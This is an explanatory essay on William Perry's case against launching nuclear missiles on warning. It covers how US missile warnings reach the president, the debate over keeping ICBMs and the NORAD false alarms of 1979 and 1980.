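# William Perry on false alarms, launch on warning and automated nuclear risk

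## William Perry's work at Stanford, and how a missile warning reaches the president

William J. Perry (born 1927) is an American mathematician and engineer who was US Secretary of Defense from 1994 to 1997 and later taught at Stanford University. He argues that the United States is more likely to start a nuclear war by mistake than to suffer a surprise attack, and that US planners have prepared for the less likely of the two. He fears a false alarm in which a sensor or computer reports incoming missiles that do not exist, and a president with only minutes to respond orders a launch. Perry wants the United States to give up the option of launching on such a warning. Defenders of the option reply that an enemy might be more tempted to strike if it knew that the United States would keep its missiles in their silos until the warheads landed.

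The dispute is about a few minutes in the operation of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the sensors, computers, links and people that carry warnings up to the president and orders back down.

### From Soviet missile signals to the Pentagon

Perry served with the US Army in occupied Japan, where he saw the ruins of Tokyo and Okinawa, and then earned three degrees in mathematics. In 1954 he joined a California defense laboratory owned by the electronics company Sylvania. One of his early tasks was to estimate how many lives the United States could save by jamming the guidance signals of attacking Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Jerry Brown, then governor of California, wrote in the New York Review of Books article *A Stark Nuclear Warning* that jamming would cut the immediate deaths from a medium-size attack from 75 million to 25 million.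 Perry concluded that no acceptable defense against a mass nuclear attack was possible, and he has never changed his mind.

In 1964 Perry founded ESL, a company that intercepted and interpreted signals from Soviet missile tests, and he ran it until 1977, according to *William J. Perry*, his staff biography at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). He then served in President Carter's administration as under secretary of defense for research and engineering until 1981. He is best known from those years for stealth aircraft and precision weapons, but he also oversaw a new generation of nuclear arms. He helped start the B-2 bomber program, gave the old B-52s cruise missiles, rescued the Trident submarine program and worked on the MX, an ICBM with ten warheads. While he held this job, a watch officer woke him one night with a false report of a Soviet attack.

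Perry co-directed CISAC from 1988 to 1993, then returned to the Pentagon as deputy secretary of defense and became secretary in February 1994. There he oversaw the dismantling of some 8,000 nuclear weapons in the United States and the former Soviet Union, and helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up those on their soil. In an interview for CISAC's *Perry's new class*, he said of his later campaigning, "I think I have some responsibility since I helped build those weapons."

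### Teaching and campaigning at Stanford

After leaving office in 1997, Perry returned to Stanford. He and Ash Carter, a Harvard professor who later also became defense secretary, ran the Preventive Defense Project, which CNAS's *William J. Perry* describes as a research collaboration between the two universities. "Preventive defense" was Perry's name for a policy of stopping threats from arising rather than deterring them once they exist. The model case was paying to remove stray Soviet warheads.

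He also taught a course called "Technology and National Security" with Siegfried Hecker, a nuclear scientist at CISAC. In the winter of 2013–14 he added "Living at the Nuclear Brink: Yesterday & Today", which began with the ruins he had seen in Japan and then covered the arms race, nuclear terrorism and the risk of regional wars. Perry built it around five lessons from his own life. Four came from the bombing of Japan, his calculations of the deaths in a nuclear war, his intelligence work during the Cuban missile crisis, and the night-time false alarm. The fifth came from the dismantling of nuclear weapons in the 1990s, which he saw as evidence that governments can reduce the danger when they choose to.

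The classroom course was a pilot for a free online one. The online course ran for ten weeks from October 4, 2016, according to Stanford News' *William Perry to educate public on nuclear weapons, threats in new Stanford* (2016). It covered the invention of nuclear weapons, their spread, the Cold War, the newer dangers of terrorism and new nuclear states, and the policies open to the United States. Each week Perry appeared with other specialists, including the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work on accidents in nuclear command bears directly on false alarms, and Andrei Kokoshin, a former Russian deputy defense minister. Perry went online because, in his view, the public does not see the nuclear danger and US policy therefore does not match it. *A MOOC With Meaning*, a May 2017 article in which the course's designers assessed their own work, concludes that the course reached a broad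 audience and increased discussion of the threat.

A second course, "The Threat of Nuclear Terrorism", began on October 17, 2017 and lasted five weeks. The Stanford Daily's *Classy Classes* (2017) reported that a third was in preparation, on how nations could get into a nuclear war by accident. That is the subject closest to Perry's main argument, but the website of the William J. Perry Project lists only the first two.

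Perry founded the project in 2013 to educate the public, and his daughter Robin, his son David and his granddaughter Lisa have all worked on it. It began with a summer "boot camp" where he asked a dozen high school and college students how to reach people their age. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *CISAC takes global security lessons online*, they told him that their generation did not get its information from books or television. The project has since produced short videos and a nine-part podcast, as well as two books: Perry's memoir and *The Button*, a history of presidential launch authority that he wrote with Tom Collina.

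His most widely read work on the subject is a much shorter article, printed in the *Wall Street Journal* on January 4, 2007. Perry wrote it with George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, both Republican former secretaries of state, and Sam Nunn, a Democrat who had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2007) called for the eventual abolition of nuclear weapons and listed eight steps towards it. The first was to change the Cold War posture of deployed weapons to increase warning time and so reduce the danger of accidental or unauthorized use.

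The four men went into more detail in a second article in January 2008, collected in Shultz, Perry and colleagues (2011), *Toward a World without Nuclear Weapons*. They asked for longer warning and decision times for all nuclear-armed ballistic missiles, and called it "unnecessary and dangerous" to rely on launch procedures that leave leaders too little time for careful decisions. They also warned that hackers might get into a nuclear state's command system. They suggested that, once trust between them had grown, the United States and Russia add physical barriers to the launch sequence, which each could verify. Perry was thus already raising false alarms and hacking publicly in 2008 as one part of a disarmament program, and he later made them the center of his argument.

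### *My Journey at the Nuclear Brink*

*My Journey at the Nuclear Brink*, the memoir Stanford University Press published in November 2015, is the fullest account of how Perry reached his views. Perry (2015) argues that nuclear weapons now endanger American security instead of providing it, and that a nuclear catastrophe is more likely than it was during the Cold War. He describes three kinds of catastrophe: a terrorist bomb, a regional war, such as one between India and Pakistan, and a war between the great powers that starts by accident or miscalculation.

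The *Table of Contents for My Journey at the Nuclear Brink* lists 25 chapters after an opening about an imagined terrorist bomb in Washington. The chapters mostly follow the order of Perry's life, except for the first, on the Cuban missile crisis, which Perry thinks the world survived as much by luck as by good management. Chapter 7 covers the nuclear buildup he led under Carter. In Chapter 8, on nuclear alerts, he uses his own night-time call to reflect on how hard it is to reason well under such pressure. Eight chapters follow him through the Clinton years, and the last two cover his articles with Shultz, Kissinger and Nunn and the prospects for abolishing nuclear weapons.

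Reviewers were respectful. Brown wrote that he knew of nobody who understood the science and politics of modern weapons better than Perry, and he endorsed the argument almost without reservation. Publishers Weekly's review, *My Journey at the Nuclear Brink*, called the book a "sincere and nontriumphalist memoir". The most searching review was *Nuclear Weapons Redux* by Roger Harrison, a former ambassador who had served on the National Security Council staff. Harrison admired the book but doubted that Perry had been as single-minded about nuclear danger in his youth as he remembers. He also caught Perry in a contradiction. Late in 2015 Perry had opposed a new nuclear cruise missile and preferred an updated version of the B61 bomb, which can be guided and has an adjustable yield. Critics of the B61 fear that these features make it easier to use. Harrison also thought the book's tone should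 have been less fair-minded and more combative, given the dangers Perry describes.

None of this touches the claim about false alarms, which depends on how the warning system works and how it has failed.

### The warning chain in 1979

US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the missile warning system in detail after it had produced several false alerts. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* was their report to the Armed Services Committee, of which Nunn was then a member.

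The warning chain begins with satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch. The system compares the heat signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat, which can cause false detections. Engineers could reduce these by making the sensors less sensitive, but then they might miss a real launch.

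Ground radars come next, and they track a solid object in flight rather than a rocket's flame. Pave Paws radars scanned for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) off the east and west coasts, and two older radars in Florida covered the Gulf of Mexico. For ICBMs, the first radar contact would come from the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). Checking one kind of sensor against another is called dual phenomenology. The reasoning is that a natural event that looks like a rocket flame to a satellite is unlikely also to produce a radar echo moving along a missile's path. Errors can also enter later, in the computers and lines that carry the data, and then the cross-check helps only if somebody checks the original sensor data.

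In 1979, how easily command posts could check a missile warning depended on the type of missile. Four posts received warnings: NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command in Colorado that assesses attacks on North America; the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and ICBMs; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a reserve center in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws radars sent their data directly to all four. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis of any submarine attack, so they had two separate calculations to compare. All other sensors, including the BMEWS radars, reported only to NORAD, so the other posts saw only what NORAD passed on.

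When the data suggested a threat, or were merely ambiguous, the four posts began a conference by telephone. There were three levels.

- **Missile display conference.** Duty officers at the command posts evaluated the data, until the commander of NORAD judged whether a threat existed. In 1979 and the first half of 1980 they held 3,703 routine ones, for events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and another 147 to examine possible threats to North America.
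- **Threat assessment conference.** If the NORAD commander thought a threat possible, more senior people joined, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They could order first steps to protect the forces. Four took place in the same eighteen months.
- **Missile attack conference.** This brought in all the senior officials, including the president. Up to October 1980 nobody had ever convened one.

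The figures can support either side. Officers dismissed nearly all the suspicious signals at the lowest level, and none reached the president through this procedure, but the officers had to examine a possible attack about twice a week.

The president is at the top of the chain and has sole authority, meaning the power to order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent.

### How many minutes

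An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. A submarine-launched missile can arrive sooner, because the submarine may be much closer to its target. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents with commentary, gives the warning time as 25 to 30 minutes from satellites and about 15 minutes from the BMEWS radars of the early 1960s. On those figures, a president who wants radar confirmation of a satellite warning has to wait until an ICBM attack is roughly halfway to the United States.

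More of the time goes to assessing the data, convening the conferences and finding the president. Time must also be left for the launch order to reach the crews and for the missiles to clear their silos before the warheads arrive. The president has the time in between to decide. The National Security Archive quotes a figure of three to seven minutes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House aide and later defense secretary, who got it from Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Other common estimates run from five to ten minutes. All these numbers are approximate, since the time varies with the kind of attack and how long the officers below the president take to agree.

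Missiles launched from submarines could shorten the time further. Hart and Goldwater pointed out that these missiles might destroy many ground sensors and command posts early in an attack, leaving the United States dependent on whatever was airborne. A president who waited would then have less information and fewer ways to send an order.

### Launching or waiting

A president who hears that missiles are on the way can retaliate at once or wait. *Launch on warning* means firing nuclear missiles because sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. US officials prefer the term *launch under attack*, meaning a launch that the president orders once several sensors have confirmed the attack. Critics say the difference is slight, since in both cases the president acts on sensor data before any warhead has exploded. *Riding out an attack* means waiting until warheads have exploded,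 which confirms that the attack is real, before deciding whether and how to retaliate.

The option to launch under attack became part of US war plans in the late 1970s, shortly before the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, believes that adopting this option weakened older safeguards, such as the need to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

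The pressure to decide quickly comes almost entirely from the ICBMs. Bombers can take off on a doubtful warning and turn back if it proves false. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, so their missiles will still be available an hour or a day later. The American ICBMs sit in fixed silos at known locations, and a large, accurate attack could destroy most of them on the ground. A president who waits may lose them, but if the president launches them on a false warning, nobody can call them back. During the Carter administration, Perry looked for a way to base the MX missile so that it would survive an attack, but neither he nor his successors found one. He now proposes scrapping the land-based missiles altogether.

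## The case against launch on warning and the case for keeping it

### Perry's argument

From 2015 to 2022, Perry repeated largely the same argument for scrapping the ICBMs. It starts from the fact that the missiles sit in fixed silos, so a president who wants to be sure of using them must launch them before Russian warheads arrive. In *Why It's Safe to Scrap America's ICBMs*, Perry (2016) put the time for this decision at less than 30 minutes, roughly a missile's whole flight time. In WHRO's *Ex-Defense Chief William Perry On False Missile Warnings*, a 2018 radio interview after a false missile alert in Hawaii, he put it at five to ten minutes and added that the president might have no time to consult advisers.

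Perry then argues that the president would gain little by launching early. The submarines at sea could still retaliate after an attack, so an early launch would save only the ICBMs. *Former SecDef* (Seck, 2015) reports that he told reporters in December 2015 that no reasonable definition of deterrence requires ICBMs. Waiting when the warning is real would mean losing some missiles the country could do without, while launching on a false warning would start a nuclear war, because nobody can recall the missiles.

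Perry's most modest remedy is a policy of riding out an attack. It needs no new law or equipment, but it leaves the ICBMs in place, and a later president could reverse it. In a statement included in NukeWatch's *No To a New Generation of ICBMs*, Perry said that as long as the ICBMs exist, a president might launch them in response to a false alarm.

A more ambitious step is to end the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. In 2022 Perry urged President Biden to involve some members of Congress in any decision to use nuclear weapons, unless an enemy had already used them against the United States. The rule would cover launch on warning, because no warhead has landed when a warning comes in. The president could not bring in members of Congress within five to ten minutes, so in practice he or she would have to wait. Perry was also thinking of presidents impaired by drink, medication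 or Alzheimer's disease, and wrote that all three had happened. He also wanted Biden to declare that the United States would never use nuclear weapons first.

Retiring the ICBMs is the most far-reaching proposal. Perry would do it by letting the present missiles age without replacing them. "I simply would not recapitalize it," he said of the force in a January 2016 interview that the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation critical of US nuclear policy, later quoted. He did not expect the government to agree, because it wanted to match Russia's forces, not just deter Russia.

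### Surprise attack or blunder

*The Button* (2020), by Perry and Tom Collina of the Ploughshares Fund, centers on a comparison of two risks. According to Zack Brown's article on the book, they call the danger of a surprise Russian attack "vanishingly small", and smaller than the danger that the United States starts a nuclear war by mistake. The book opens with a scenario in which a cyberattack makes phantom missiles appear on American screens and the president responds by launching real ones. Collina attributes the old policy's survival to inertia, since careers and contracts depend on the weapons.

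Perry (2017) went further in *The Risk of ‘Blundering’ Into Nuclear War*, writing that a surprise attack was never the real threat, even during the Cold War. He cites the Cuban missile crisis as evidence. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted a nuclear war, yet the captain of a Soviet submarine was preparing to fire a nuclear torpedo at an American destroyer, and two fellow officers had to vote him down.

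The Cuban missile crisis is good evidence that leaders can come close to a war that none of them wants. It is weaker evidence about launch on warning, because the danger came from invasion plans, depth charges and poor intelligence, not from a false report of missiles. A promise to ride out an attack would have removed none of these. The absence of a Soviet surprise attack does not settle the matter either. Perry concludes that deterrence works and that there is little to fear from a planned attack, while defenders of the ICBMs reply that keeping them ready to launch is part of what deters one.

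### What a low probability adds up to

In 2015 Perry said a mistaken launch had "a very low probability of happening, but a high order of disaster". Even if the risk is small each year, the chance of at least one mistaken launch grows over time. If an event has a chance *p* of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1 in 1,000 a year, that gives 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, over 50 years. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026), a lecture by a Harvard specialist in nuclear policy, uses the same yearly figure to make this point about nuclear war in general.

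The figure is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. An annual risk of 1 in 10,000 gives a 50-year risk of 0.5%, while 1 in 100 gives nearly 40%. No president has launched on a false alarm, but that does little to narrow this range. Even at 1 in 100 a year, the United States would have had about a 62% chance of avoiding a mistaken launch in the 47 years since 1979.

If a war started by a mistaken launch would be about as bad as one started by a deliberate Russian attack, the United States should give up launch on warning when the yearly chance of a mistaken launch is greater than the increase in the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from giving it up. Suppose the chance of a mistaken launch is 1 in 1,000 a year. If giving up launch on warning raised the yearly chance of a Russian attack by 1 in 10,000, the country would be much safer without it, but an increase of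 1 in 500 would put the country in more danger. Perry thinks the increase would be close to zero. His opponents disagree, mainly because of how the silos look to a Russian planner.

### Uncertainty as a deterrent

In 1970 Harold Brown, later Carter's defense secretary, argued that the possibility of launch on warning would make a Soviet attack on the Minuteman ICBMs "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The science adviser Richard Garwin also thought it could strengthen deterrence. President Reagan later signed a directive that the United States should not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but should leave Soviet planners in strong doubt about how it would respond. But in 1979 William Odom, an officer on Carter's national security staff, wanted launch on warning removed from the war plan because the warning sensors were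 not good enough and the missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos".

Adam Lowther, a deterrence analyst, and Derek Williams, an Air Force officer, give a detailed modern version of the defense in War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*. They argue that if Russia knew the ICBMs would stay in their silos, it could fire one wave of warheads, use satellites to find the surviving silos, and fire again at those. If the ICBMs might launch at any moment, Russia has to commit far more warheads at the start and may still hit empty silos. They expected the option to matter more if Russia built up its arsenal beyond the limits of New START, the last treaty restricting US and Russian nuclear forces. That treaty expired in February 2026.

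Perry does not answer the two-wave scenario in these articles and interviews. His general reply is that the Russians are not suicidal and that the submarines would retaliate whatever happened to the silos. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2024) argues in *The Author Responds* that if 1,000 warheads on submarines at sea do not deter an attacker, a policy of launching ICBMs on warning will not either.

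Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp of MIT estimated how many American ICBMs would survive if the United States waited instead of launching on warning. *Launch Under Attack*, in War on the Rocks, describes their simulations of four Russian attacks on the 400 deployed missiles. They ran each simulation 10,000 times and assumed that every Russian weapon worked. About 205 missiles survived an attack with one warhead per silo, and about 102 survived an attack with all of Russia's deployed ballistic missiles.

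They also compared the surviving missiles with the targets. By their count, a full American launch would need 300 of the 400 warheads for Russian silos and bases, leaving 100 for everything else. After an all-out attack, Russia would already have used the weapons at those silos and bases, so the 102 surviving missiles could cover the remaining targets about as well as those 100 warheads would have.

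That second result depends on Russia firing everything at once, whereas in Lowther and Williams's scenario it holds weapons back for another wave. The simulations support Perry's argument for riding out an attack, but they weaken one of his arguments for scrapping ICBMs. If a quarter of the missiles would survive even the worst case, there is less pressure to "use them or lose them."

### An option and not an obligation

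Perry often refers to a "launch-on-warning policy", and his opponents object to the phrase. Matthew Costlow, who wrote the National Institute for Public Policy's *Safety in Diversity*, a study of the strategic value of ICBMs, calls fears of false alarms unfounded. In *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs* (2024), he describes launch under attack as one option among many, valuable because it complicates an enemy's plans. Peter Huessy, a defense consultant and one of Perry's most persistent critics, goes further in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, saying that the United States would probably ride out almost any attack and that its forces "are postured so we can always wait". The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* argues that an unclear warning is a reason not to launch, because launching on a false alarm would be much worse than waiting out an attack.

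Anyone who makes this argument accepts much of Perry's case. If the forces can always wait, launching early has little military value, and the option is useful because Russia does not know whether the president would wait. To keep Russia uncertain, the United States has to stay ready to launch within minutes.

Bruce Blair, the command specialist, thought that this readiness pushes a president towards launching, whatever the official policy is. In *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007), the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis quotes Blair's description of the procedure as "going to war by checklist". Lewis doubted that "hair trigger" was a helpful name for keeping missiles ready to fire within minutes of an order, but he shared Blair's worry about how people perform under such stress. Perry, too, has called the launch an option, but he fears that a president woken in the middle of the night would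 take it.

Costlow also points to the safeguards. Launch centers can send orders that block a launch, the missiles have manual locks and safety pins, and the Air Force looks for ways somebody might fire one without permission. Von Hippel replies that he was writing about a different danger, that the president might give a valid order because of a false warning. Locks and pins wouldn't prevent that launch, because the crews would be following a valid order when they removed them. Lowther and Williams make the more relevant point that the warning system has several layers, and that whenever one has failed, another has caught the mistake. How reassuring that record is depends on what happened in 1979 and 1980.

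### Targets and insurance

Huessy also argues that the ICBMs are useful as targets. In a reply to Perry for the Gatestone Institute, he counted more than 500 American nuclear targets, most of them silos and launch control centers spread over five states. Without the ICBMs there would be fewer than ten: three bomber bases, two submarine bases and a handful of submarines at sea. Huessy thinks so few targets would tempt an attacker.

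Dodge (2025), in *Political Objectives, Nuclear Forces, and the Enduring Value*, lists Perry's 2016 article among the calls she opposes and adds that warheads aimed at silos cannot hit other targets. She cites calculations that a US–Russian nuclear war might cause 75 million casualties with the ICBMs and 125 million without them.

These arguments support having ICBMs much more than launching them early. A silo absorbs Russian warheads even if its missile stays inside, so the United States could keep the missiles and still promise to ride out an attack. Perry counters that ICBMs are destabilizing because they invite attack. Huessy's count also treats a submarine at sea like a silo, although Russia would first have to find the submarine. An attacker may also be able to destroy the silos without nuclear warheads before long. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) expected precise conventional weapons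 to threaten the silos well before the next ICBM reaches the end of its planned life in 2075.

The defenders' other argument is that ICBMs are insurance against the loss of the submarine force. Huessy reports a former navy chief's warning that new technology may make the oceans "transparent" and the submarines easy to find. Perry accepts that ICBMs once provided this insurance, but he wrote in 2016 that it was no longer necessary. Montoya and Kemp find no evidence that submarines are becoming vulnerable, and add that the United States could bring back launch under attack if that changed. Retiring the ICBMs would be far harder to reverse than a policy of riding out an attack, so the insurance argument is a stronger objection to retirement.

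Perry's case is weaker on bombers. He says the United States could launch them on a warning and recall them, but Lowther and Williams point out that bombers have not stood on daily nuclear alert since 1991. Crews would first have to take the weapons out of storage and load them, and they would not have time to do that in a surprise attack. Perry is therefore relying almost entirely on the submarines.

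### Decide under attack

Admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposes a middle course in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019). The president could launch on a false warning, or could doubt a real one and die before ordering a response. To avoid both, Winnefeld would let the president give an order that takes effect a few hours later, an option he calls "decide under attack". Submarines, bombers and any surviving ICBMs would carry out the order unless the president canceled it first.

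| President's choice | If the warning is false | If the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | The United States starts a nuclear war | The United States retaliates with all its forces, including ICBMs |
| Give no order | A close call | Retaliation may fail if the president dies |
| Order a delayed launch | The president cancels the order | The remaining forces retaliate, even if the president is dead |

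The delayed order has an advantage over riding out an attack, because killing the president would not prevent retaliation. It could still cause a mistaken launch if the president gave the order on a false warning and then died or lost contact with the forces. Winnefeld considers that combination extremely unlikely.

He would keep the ICBMs and let a president who is certain of an attack launch immediately. A president who is certain but wrong could still start a war. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, want the delayed order to replace launch under attack, because they think having the option of an immediate launch at all pressures the president to hurry. Their version is closer to Perry's position, though it keeps the ICBMs and the president's sole authority. It would not satisfy Lowther and Williams, because Russia could again expect a strike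 to hit missiles still in their silos.

### US launch policy and the Sentinel missile

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Montoya and Kemp quote, keeps the option to launch under attack but "does not rely on" it for a credible response. It describes US forces as able to withstand an initial attack, and the ICBMs as on "day-to-day alert" but not on a "hair trigger". Dodge wrote in a US military journal in December 2025 that the ICBMs are always on alert and that crews can launch them within minutes of a presidential decision. In peacetime the missiles are aimed at the open ocean. This limits the damage from an accidental launch but not from a mistaken order, because crews set the real targets when they receive an order.

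Officials in 2026 have presented new weapons as the way to keep deterrence credible. In March, Admiral Rich Correll, who heads Strategic Command, listed the Sentinel ICBM among the weapons that would keep the deterrent credible for decades, according to U.S. Strategic Command's *The Triad* (2026). In April, Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary of war responsible for nuclear deterrence, told a House subcommittee that the United States must deter two nuclear peers for the first time in its history (*Statement of Dr. Robert Kadlec*, 2026).

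The Sentinel, the new generation of missiles that Perry did not want the government to build, is to replace the Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970. The program is late, and Losey (2026) reports in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* that its expected cost had risen from $77.7 billion to about $160 billion by January 2024, which triggered a Pentagon review. In July 2024 the Pentagon decided to continue, but withdrew its approval for full development until the Air Force had restructured the program. In February 2026 the Air Force expected a new approval by the end of the year and the first operational missiles in the early 2030s.

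Meanwhile, the contractor has assembled an inert Sentinel missile, and flight tests are due in 2027, according to Stassis (2026), in *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*. The Air Force found the old silos too worn or too expensive to reuse and now plans 450 new ones. Hadley (2026), in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, reports that up to 120 of them may be on land the Air Force does not yet own. The Air Force intends to deploy 400 Sentinels and keep them in service until at least 2080.

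## What the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show

Perry's best-known evidence for the danger of false alarms is a telephone call he received while he was under secretary of defense. He says a watch officer woke him at about 3 a.m. and told him that a warning computer was showing 200 Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officer had already decided that the alarm was false, and he was calling about the faulty computer, since Perry had no part in ordering a launch. According to Perry, the cause turned out to be a training tape loaded by mistake.

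Declassified documents confirm that the US warning system produced alarms much like the one Perry describes. None of those alarms matches his story in every detail, and people who retell it sometimes date it to 1979 and sometimes to 1980.

### The test attack of November 9, 1979

On November 9, 1979, the warning display at NORAD's command post in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack, and the computers automatically sent the same picture to other command posts. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the alarm to President Carter in a top-secret memorandum, held in the White House file *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). A test scenario had got into the live warning system, and the officers on duty could not tell at first that the alarm was false.

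Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) noticed something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had reported no launches. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, whose members concluded less than six minutes after the first alert that the alarm was false. According to the National Security Archive, ten fighters still took off, as did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though Carter was not on board.

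Some later writers describe a larger reaction. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, wrote that bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, wrote that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert. But Brown told Carter that the military had not activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Brown had a reason to reassure the president, but his memorandum was secret, and he admitted other mistakes in it. Bomber crews did start their engines in June 1980, so these writers may have confused the two alarms.

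Accounts also differ on what NORAD concluded. The National Security Archive wrote in the headline of a 2020 posting that NORAD decided an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. But Laslie (2020), NORAD's deputy historian, writes in *The storied history of Cheyenne Mountain* that the test data ran for about three minutes, and that about eight minutes passed before NORAD was confident that there was no attack. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the same figures.

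The headline is probably wrong. If NORAD had believed the attack was real, the next step would have been a missile attack conference with the president, and nobody called one. NORAD officers also told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false. Brown's figure of six minutes and Laslie's of eight can both be right if the Pentagon conference reached its view before NORAD formally gave its own.

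NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation got onto the live display in a way nobody could explain. Newspapers reported at the time that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, which the Archive calls a distortion. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that his investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money.

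Brown told Carter that the alarm was on the whole reassuring, because people had corrected the computer's mistake in time. He added that a new rule on connecting the test computer had removed the chance of a repeat.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

The next computer alarms came less than seven months later and had a different cause. In another memorandum to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown described three alarms within two weeks. On May 28 the SAC screens showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and screens at the reserve command center in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. The missiles disappeared from the screens before anyone reacted.

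The longest alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on June 3. The SAC screens showed two submarine-launched missiles and, seconds later, 200. In less than two minutes, SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. After six minutes, the screens showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the BMEWS radars. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screens showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and then 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed.

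None of this appeared on NORAD's own screens. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other posts to test the lines, in the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros for the numbers of missiles. A 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared these messages failed and randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Hart and Goldwater investigated and found that NORAD had no way to see what it was sending. Officers at the other posts checked the data coming directly from the sensors and found no missiles. They also noticed that the numbers made no sense as an attack and differed from one post to another.

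The officers agreed within minutes that the alarm was false, but ending it took half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure everybody knew there was no threat. The conference prompted Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post. The president's command post taxied into position for takeoff before the Pentagon told it to hold, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated after Carter read it. A NORAD chronology, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), adds that the Atlantic commander wrongly reported signs of submarine-launched missiles. An officer looking for confirmation of an attack could have mistaken that report for it.

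On June 6 NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as on June 3 to find the fault, and the fault recurred. The SAC screens showed 2,000 ICBMs, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Technicians had installed a program to catch the error after the June 3 alarm, but it did not work. NORAD then switched to a backup computer, and later changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before sending crews to their bombers.

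Brown was less reassuring than he had been in November. He told Carter that the alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and he called the situation "very serious". He still trusted the officers to prevent a launch. In July he reported that NORAD could not get the suspect chip to fail again in tests, and warned that an unrelated fault might cause another false alarm.

### Which alarm woke Perry?

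Perry's story has features of both alarms.

| | Perry's account | November 9, 1979 | June 3, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About 3 a.m. | 3 a.m. or 8:50 a.m., depending on the account | 2:26 to about 2:58 a.m. |
| Missiles on the screens | 200 | More than 200 from submarines; 1,400 in the Archive's headline | 2, then 200, then 2,020 |
| Cause | A training tape | A test scenario | A faulty chip |

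The tape matches the November alarm, and the number fits either alarm. The hour is harder to use as evidence because published accounts disagree about when the November alarm happened. UPI (2019) puts it at 3 a.m., while Stephen Schwartz, a specialist in the history of nuclear weapons, puts it at 8:50 a.m. Brown's memorandum gives no hour, and defense officials told reporters only that it happened in the morning, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). If Schwartz is right, nobody woke Perry at 3 a.m. because of the November alarm.

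The June alarm fits the time of the call well. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, so an officer who telephoned at three would already have known that there was no attack. But no tape was involved, and the missiles appeared only on other people's screens, not on those of an officer calling from NORAD.

Perry was responsible for Pentagon technology during both alarms, so he may have combined the hour of one with the cause of the other in his memory. Or he may have received the call in November and misremembered the hour. Brown's memoranda, NORAD's chronology and the Senate report do not mention a call to Perry, so they do not show which explanation is correct.

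Sources also disagree about the date of a more famous call. Robert Gates, the former defense secretary, wrote that William Odom, Zbigniew Brzezinski's military assistant, woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. He did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates, like Perry, blamed exercise tapes. The National Security Archive (2012) and Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) date the call to November 9, 1979, but a nearly identical article by Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980.

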